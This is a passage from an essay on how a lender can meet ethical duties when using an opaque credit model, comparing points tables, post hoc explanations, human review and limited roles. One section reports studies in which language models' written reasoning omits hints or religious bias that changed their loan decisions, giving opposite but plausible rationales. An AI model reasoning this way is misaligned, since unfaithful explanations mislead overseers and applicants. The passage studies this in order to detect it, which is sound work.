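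The French rule also differs from a pro tanto duty because it makes no exception for a model that prevents serious mistakes. An official therefore can't defend an inexplicable algorithm by proving that it makes fewer errors than his colleagues. This may sometimes lead to worse decisions, but an exception for accurate models would be easy to abuse, because the office that wanted to use the model would usually measure its accuracy itself.

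Lenders may have a moral duty to avoid opaque models even though few laws ban them. Legislators need rules that a regulator can enforce, and a regulator can easily check whether a lender sent a letter giving reasons, but not whether it considered the applicant properly. Similarly, courts enforce contracts but not most promises between friends, even when breaking them is wrong.

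## Choosing an arrangement that meets the duties

A lender that obeys all of these laws still has to decide what to do with its opaque model. It can replace the model with a readable one, attach explanations to it, switch to a language model that writes out its reasoning, have a person review each output, or limit the model to a narrower task. If it starts from the duties, as Grant and colleagues recommend, it should ask which duties each arrangement would let it meet. It should also ask how it would detect a failure, because some arrangements can fail for years without anyone noticing.

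### A points table

The short list of rules fits into a small table, in which each point stands for one percentage point of default risk.

| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| Everyone starts with | 4 |
| Missed a payment in the past year | +6 |
| Debts above 40% of income | +4 |
| Five years or more in the same job | −2 |
| The lender approves totals | below 10 |

Three yes-or-no facts allow only eight kinds of applicant, so a reviewer can work out every possible result in a few minutes. Applicants who haven't missed a payment score 2, 4, 6 or 8, and all of them get the loan. Applicants who have missed a payment score 8, 10, 12 or 14 and get the loan only if they score 8, which requires both low debts and five years in the same job.

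The reviewer can see from the table that debts alone never lead to a refusal. Someone who owes three times her income but has never missed a payment scores 8 and gets the loan. If the lender didn't intend this, it can add a row for very heavy debts. The reviewer can also see that there is no exception for someone who missed a payment while in hospital, and that the last fact in the table favours older people and those who haven't taken time off to look after a child.

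She can then compare the points with repayment records. If borrowers with heavy debts and no missed payment default 13% of the time instead of 8%, debts should count for more. She can't check the totals of 10, 12 and 14 this way, because the lender refuses everyone with those totals.

Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, gives an even simpler loan rule. It approves anyone who earns more than 5,000 euros a month and anyone who earns more than 3,000 and has no debt, and it refuses everyone else. Robbins calls the rule problematic. It approves someone who earns 5,100 euros and has large debts, but refuses someone who earns 4,900 and owes 50. A realistic rule would have many more conditions, but a person could still trace any decision through them.

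A points table can meet the evidential duties if people check its rows, and the duty to use an acceptable rule if people have debated the rule. It can't provide individual consideration. The most likely failure is that nobody reviews the table after the first year. One sign of this would be that officers keep asking for the same exception and the table never changes.

### Explanations made after the fact

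If the lender keeps its opaque model, it can produce post hoc explanations of two common kinds, local approximations and counterfactuals. The best-known way to make a local approximation is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). For the applicant at 14%, it would work roughly like this:

1. A program makes several thousand copies of her file, each with a few changes.
2. It runs every copy through the opaque model and records the estimates.
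3. It gives the most weight to the copies that are most like her real file.
4. It fits a simple formula that predicts the recorded estimates as closely as possible.
5. It reports the largest terms in the formula as the explanation.

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) point out in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that the explanation then describes a simpler model, which behaves like the original for similar inputs. The explanation can still expose a serious fault. If it shows that an image classifier labels an animal a wolf because of snow in the picture, the developers know that something has gone wrong.

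A formula can be accurate near the applicant's file and still mislead her. Suppose her debts are 42% of her income, and in the copies they range from 40% to 44%. Within that range, the formula is correct that each percentage point of debt adds half a point to the estimate. She works out that reducing her debts to just under 34% would bring her estimate below 10%. She pays them down to that level, but the opaque model treats all debts under 40% alike, so her estimate falls only to 13%.

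A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have altered the decision. A program tries changes to the applicant's file, runs each version through the model and keeps the smallest change that leads to approval. Someone has to decide what counts as small, since there is no natural way to compare two more years in a job with 1,000 less debt. The lender might then write, "We would have approved you if you had missed no payment and had been in your job for three years." If the program ran that version of the file, the statement is true of the current model. But it describes only one alternative, and it may no longer hold if the lender retrains the model.

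Robbins doubts that anyone can check whether a post hoc explanation is correct. The point of machine learning is to find patterns that people can't put into words, so checking an explanation is like checking a translation from a language we don't know. Someone who knows no German can't tell whether a German sentence means "have a nice day".

This seems too pessimistic about local approximations. The lender could make 500 new copies of the file and compare the formula's estimates with the model's. An average gap of 0.3 points would be reassuring, while a gap of 3 points would show the formula was useless. But this test wouldn't show whether the model uses some combination of shops, addresses and payment dates as a proxy for race, because the formula contains only features that somebody thought to name. Robbins compares post hoc methods to an outside committee that guesses why a hiring committee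 chose someone, without speaking to its members.

Even a faithful explanation is of little use if people can't learn from it. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, reviews experiments in which people saw either a counterfactual or a score for how much each feature mattered. Their decisions improved little or not at all, and they were no better at predicting what the system would do with new cases. Robbins cites a study in which some people with advanced training in mathematics and machine learning received explanations from SHAP, another popular method, which assigns each feature a share of the output. The explanations confused them and didn't improve their performance. Buijsman thinks such results mainly reflect the weakness of current methods, and that a real understanding of the system might still help. That may be right, but lenders have to choose among current methods.

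Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) argue in *The Case Against Explainability* that machine explanations can't serve most of the four purposes of giving reasons in law, which are to improve decisions, to help people challenge them, to respect the people on both sides as agents, and to strengthen the decision-maker's authority. Someone who expects to explain her decision takes more care over it, but a program that adds reasons afterwards has no such effect on the model. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that explanations for the people affected fail the first three purposes but serve the fourth very well, which is dangerous if the explanations lead people to accept bad decisions. They are probably too harsh about the second purpose, since an applicant can use a true counterfactual to identify which record to check for mistakes.

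Post hoc explanations can therefore help the lender find some faults, but they can't show that it has met its evidential duties or that its rule is acceptable. To find out how often the explanations fail, the lender could follow up people who were refused, made the suggested change and applied again. If it told 100 people that the change would be enough and then refused 30 of them, those 30 explanations were wrong or out of date.

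### Reasoning that a language model writes out

A language model can write out a chain of thought, a series of steps in ordinary prose, before it gives its answer. This text can influence the answer, so it looks more promising than a formula fitted afterwards, but *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns against treating it as a transparent record. A chain of thought is faithful only if it describes what really caused the answer and includes every critical cause.

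In 2025, Anthropic tested whether a model's chain of thought is faithful by adding hints to the questions it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. A faithful chain of thought should mention any hint that changed the answer. Claude's did so 25% of the time and R1's 39%.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. Small differences between models don't mean much, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

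Many models produce a long working text and then a shorter answer for the user, and it also matters which of these the lender reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. The hint appeared in both texts in 32.4% of cases, only in the working text in 55.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. These figures come from a keyword search, so they may include cases where the model mentioned the hint without acknowledging its influence. Still, a lender that keeps only the final letter to the applicant discards the working text, which is the more informative record.

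Exam questions with planted hints are quite unlike loan applications. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven language models on loans, using 2,500 synthetic applications. They paired applications meant to differ in only one respect, and looked for differences that changed the approval rate but that the models seldom cited as a reason. Five of the seven models favoured women, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points. Three favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English, and two favoured a formal tone, by up to 4.8 points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often than those from the majority religion, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

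In one pair, a single sentence about religion changed the decision. When Claude refused the loan, it wrote that the applicant's debts were too high for his income. When it approved the loan, it wrote that his creditworthiness outweighed the concern about the same debt-to-income ratio. A loan officer who read either text alone would have found its argument sensible.

This weakens the earlier suggestion that people could use a model's written case as a judge uses a barrister's argument. The officer can check whether the argument is good, but she can't tell from it whether the model would have argued the opposite for someone else. A judge hears barristers for both sides, and the officer could similarly ask the model for the best cases for approval and for refusal, and decide between them herself.

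In the method used by Arcuschin and colleagues, some pairs may have differed in more ways than intended, and users must decide which influences are unfair. But the method found 34 of 40 biases that the researchers had hidden in one model's instructions. Most of the models in these studies date from 2025 or early 2026, so a lender that buys a newer one should run the tests again.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides more favourable evidence. It tests whether a model's explanation of one answer helps a second model to predict the first model's answer to a slightly different case. It reports that explanations helped for every model tested, and that models have some knowledge of themselves that outside observers lack. This is compatible with the loan results. If religion changes 4 decisions in 100, an explanation that never mentions religion can still help someone to predict the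 other 96.

Chains of thought also tend to be more faithful when the model needs them to get the answer right, according to research that *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises. This is encouraging for long calculations, but a model may not need to write anything down to approve or refuse a one-page application. Arcuschin and colleagues add that even a necessary chain of thought may leave out some of what influenced the answer. Omissions also occur when researchers haven't planted a cue. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes cases in ordinary use where the reasoning left out important parts of the model's decision.

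The lender can therefore use the prose as a source of arguments for its officers to check, but not as evidence that it has met its evidential duties. Running paired applications reveals failures that are seldom visible in the text.

### A person who reviews the output

Many organisations deal with opacity by requiring a person's approval for the model's recommendations. But that person may ignore an accurate system or trust it too much to pay attention, as in the experiments with hotel reviews and job candidates.

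Other experiments that Buijsman reviews also found too much deference. Yin and colleagues told some people that a model was 95% accurate and others that it was 60% accurate. The first group agreed with it 81% of the time and the second 75%, so the stated accuracy made little difference. When people saw that a model had been right only 55% of the time, they still agreed with it in about 75% of cases, so they must have accepted at least 20 of its 45 mistakes in every 100 cases. In a financial game run by Klingbeil and colleagues, people followed an AI's advice even when it contradicted their own assessment and the information in front of them.

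Training reviewers may not solve this. In a study of 758 consultants by Candelon and colleagues, those who used GPT-4 on a business problem did 23% worse than those who worked alone. The drop was 29% for consultants who had received a short training session on using GPT-4 and 16% for those who hadn't. A current model might have given better answers, but the consultants' willingness to copy bad ones is still concerning.

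Explanations seem to help when they make an output quick to check. Buijsman cites two studies in which explanations designed for a particular task reduced overreliance and improved performance. In an experiment by Spatola, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave answers either with or without explanations. Those who got no explanations relied on the chatbot more, and kept relying on it after its accuracy dropped.

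*Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023), a chapter in *Money, Power, and AI*, argues that even attentive reviewers can't make up for a bad tool, and that a reviewer who doesn't know the reasons behind a score can't give it the right weight. Suppose a loan officer sees a risk estimate of 14% and suspects that the applicant's postcode raised it. If the postcode added 5 points, she should treat the applicant as a 9% risk and approve the loan. If it added 1 point, the risk is 13% and she should refuse. The chapter concludes that a prediction that relies on inadmissible facts should get no weight.

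The chapter accepts some predictions without reasons. In a murder case, the program TrueAllele compared DNA found under the victim's fingernail with the defendant's. The chapter holds that statistical tests are enough for evidence like this, because the question isn't what someone will do. If a program is more accurate than people and its errors are fairly distributed, reviewers should follow it consistently, and if it is worse, nobody should use it.

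This choice is too stark for lending, where a reviewer may have information that the model lacks. A loan officer who has seen the applicant's signed contract for a new job has a good reason to depart from the model's estimate, even if the model is usually more accurate than she is.

The chapter adds a requirement from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon for predictions about what a person will do. When we impose a burden on someone for the benefit of others, we should give her a fair opportunity to avoid it by choosing appropriately. The Opioid Risk Tool, a questionnaire meant to identify patients who might misuse painkillers, doesn't meet this requirement. It counts a family history of substance abuse and, for women only, sexual abuse in childhood toward the score. Some doctors refuse to treat patients with high scores, though the patients could have done nothing about either fact. The chapter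 would therefore allow predictions about a person's behavior only if they rest solely on her own past actions and she could have found out that those actions might count against her.

This is persuasive when the burden is prison, but too strict for loans. A lender that ignored everything outside its applicants' control would have to overlook the recent bankruptcy of an applicant's employer, and might lend her money she couldn't repay. The lender still needs to know which facts its model uses so it can decide which are fair to use. The chapter suggests finding out by changing the inputs and seeing how the result changes. That is practical for ten questions, but with hundreds of inputs it misses the effects of some combinations.

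### Systems that give reviewers reasons

Baum and colleagues agree that reviewers need reasons, but are more hopeful that these can be supplied. In their example, Herbert, a personnel manager, thinks that April, a Black woman, is one of the three best applicants for a post. His software leaves her out of its top three without explanation. It may be biased, or it may have found that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so his decision will be arbitrary whether he follows the software or not. A reviewer who disagrees with an opaque recommendation therefore can't assess it, and one who already agrees gains nothing from it.

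If the software is biased and Herbert follows it, he discriminates against April without being able to know it. Baum and colleagues hold that he isn't then morally responsible for discriminating, and there may be nobody else April can properly blame.

They go a little too far in calling agreement pointless, because Herbert can be more confident in his choice if an independent and reliable assessment matches it. They concede that a track record can sometimes settle a disagreement. If the software has been right about 90% of past appointments and Herbert about 60%, he has a reason to defer to it. But such a record is hard to establish for hiring, since nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed.

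Their solution is software that gives reasons much as a human expert would. It would show Herbert which facts it relied on, whether each counted for or against April, how strongly, and whether any fact cancelled another. Suppose April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. The software treats the bribe as cancelling the credit for her degree and as counting against her integrity. Herbert, who has low moral standards, thinks such a well-connected family would be useful to the company. A counterfactual such as "we would have recommended her if there had been no bribe" wouldn't show him which of these roles the bribe played. With a full list of reasons, he could see whether he disagrees with the software's output about the facts or about what the facts count for.

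This would answer much of the worry in *Supervising Automated Decisions*. If the officer knew that the postcode had added 5 points, she could subtract them. But for complex systems, Baum and colleagues propose to find the reasons by fitting a simpler model that behaves like the original in similar cases. They admit that a lot of technical work remains, and the reasons could be wrong in the same ways as LIME's, since LIME also works this way. For a lender, the points table already provides most of what they ask for, because it lists each fact with its direction and weight and needs no approximation.

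Reviewers can meet agential duties if they actually make the decisions themselves, and practical duties if they know the reasons they are weighing. The lender could test whether reviewers are paying attention by slipping 20 files with plainly wrong estimates into a batch of 400 and counting how many they correct.

### A smaller job for the opaque model

Buijsman thinks that people must be able to explain the decision, and that they often can even if an opaque system helped them make it. Opaque systems may therefore support a decision, but they should not largely replace it and leave people only to check the output. The closer an output comes to being the decision itself, the stronger the objection to using it.

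One of Buijsman's examples is a system for diagnosing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It suggests possibilities to consider and tests that would reduce the doctors' uncertainty, rather than declaring that a patient has sepsis. The doctors can then explain their diagnosis from the test results. In a Swedish breast-screening study, a radiologist and an AI system examined each mammogram independently, and a woman went for further tests if either of them flagged it. In a third arrangement, an insurance company automatically pays claims that score well and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without the system's help. The employees pay many of these claims and can explain why they reject the others.

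These arrangements don't remove every problem with opacity. Doctors can explain a diagnosis from the tests they ordered, but may not be able to explain why the system never suggested the test that would have revealed a different illness. The insurance employee knows a claim has reached her because it scored badly, which may make her suspicious of it. The company could reduce this effect by mixing in some randomly chosen high-scoring claims.

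Automatic approval is also more likely to do harm with loans than with insurance claims, because someone who gets a loan she can't afford may end up much worse off. The lender would still need to check how often its automatically approved borrowers default, and whether the quick approvals go mostly to people from certain postcodes.

Robbins's account of when explanations are useful suggests another way to choose tasks for an opaque model, based on whether anyone can independently verify its outputs. A biopsy can confirm that a mole is cancerous, so explaining why a program flagged it is useful only for research. Other outputs, such as "the best candidate" or the refusal of a loan, have no independent test, so people need to assess the considerations behind them. In Robbins's view, post hoc methods can't reliably reveal those considerations, so people should avoid using black boxes for such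 decisions.

The two kinds of output are harder to separate than the mole example suggests. The biopsy checks only the moles the program labels cancerous. If the program labels a dangerous mole harmless, the doctor may send the patient home, so the clinic also needs to follow up the patients it didn't test.

A lender has plenty of work that is easy to verify. For example, an opaque model could compare the income on each form with the applicant's payslips and flag a form that says 4,200 instead of 42,000. An officer can confirm the mistake by looking at the payslip, without needing to know how the model found it.

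### What the lender might choose

The table compares the five arrangements. Its entries are judgments about a lender like this one, and would differ for a hospital or a parole board.

| Arrangement | Evidential duties | Acceptable rule | Agential duties | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points table | Yes, if people check the rows | Yes, if people have debated it | Only in advance | In the table, or in repayment records |
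| Opaque model with post hoc explanations | In part | Not reliably | No | Applicants follow the advice and are refused again |
| Language model with stated reasoning | Not from the text alone | Not from the text alone | Only if a person makes the decision | Paired applications get different results |
| Opaque score with human review | Only if the reviewer knows the grounds | Only if the reviewer knows the grounds | Yes, if she really decides | Reviewers miss planted errors |
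| Opaque model in a limited role | Yes, for the decisions that people make | Yes, for the decisions that people make | Yes, for the decisions that people make | Sorting favours some groups, or officers follow it |

The lender could use both models, making its decisions with the points table and using the opaque model to look for mistakes in the files. It could also let the opaque model pick out refused applicants who deserve a second look, as long as any refused applicant can ask for one. The opaque model could then help an applicant but never count against her. The officer who takes the second look would see the file and the points table, but not the opaque estimate, and would write down her reasons before the lender told anyone the result.

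Suppose the lender refuses 300 of the 1,000 applicants based on the table, and 120 of those get a second look. At half an hour each, that is 60 hours a year, which four loan officers could easily manage. The lender might lose some accuracy by not using the opaque estimates directly, but the loss is usually small for data of this kind.

The applicant at 14% is one of the 120. She sends a letter from her bank admitting that it lost her payment. The officer takes off 6 points, which brings her to 8%, and approves the loan.
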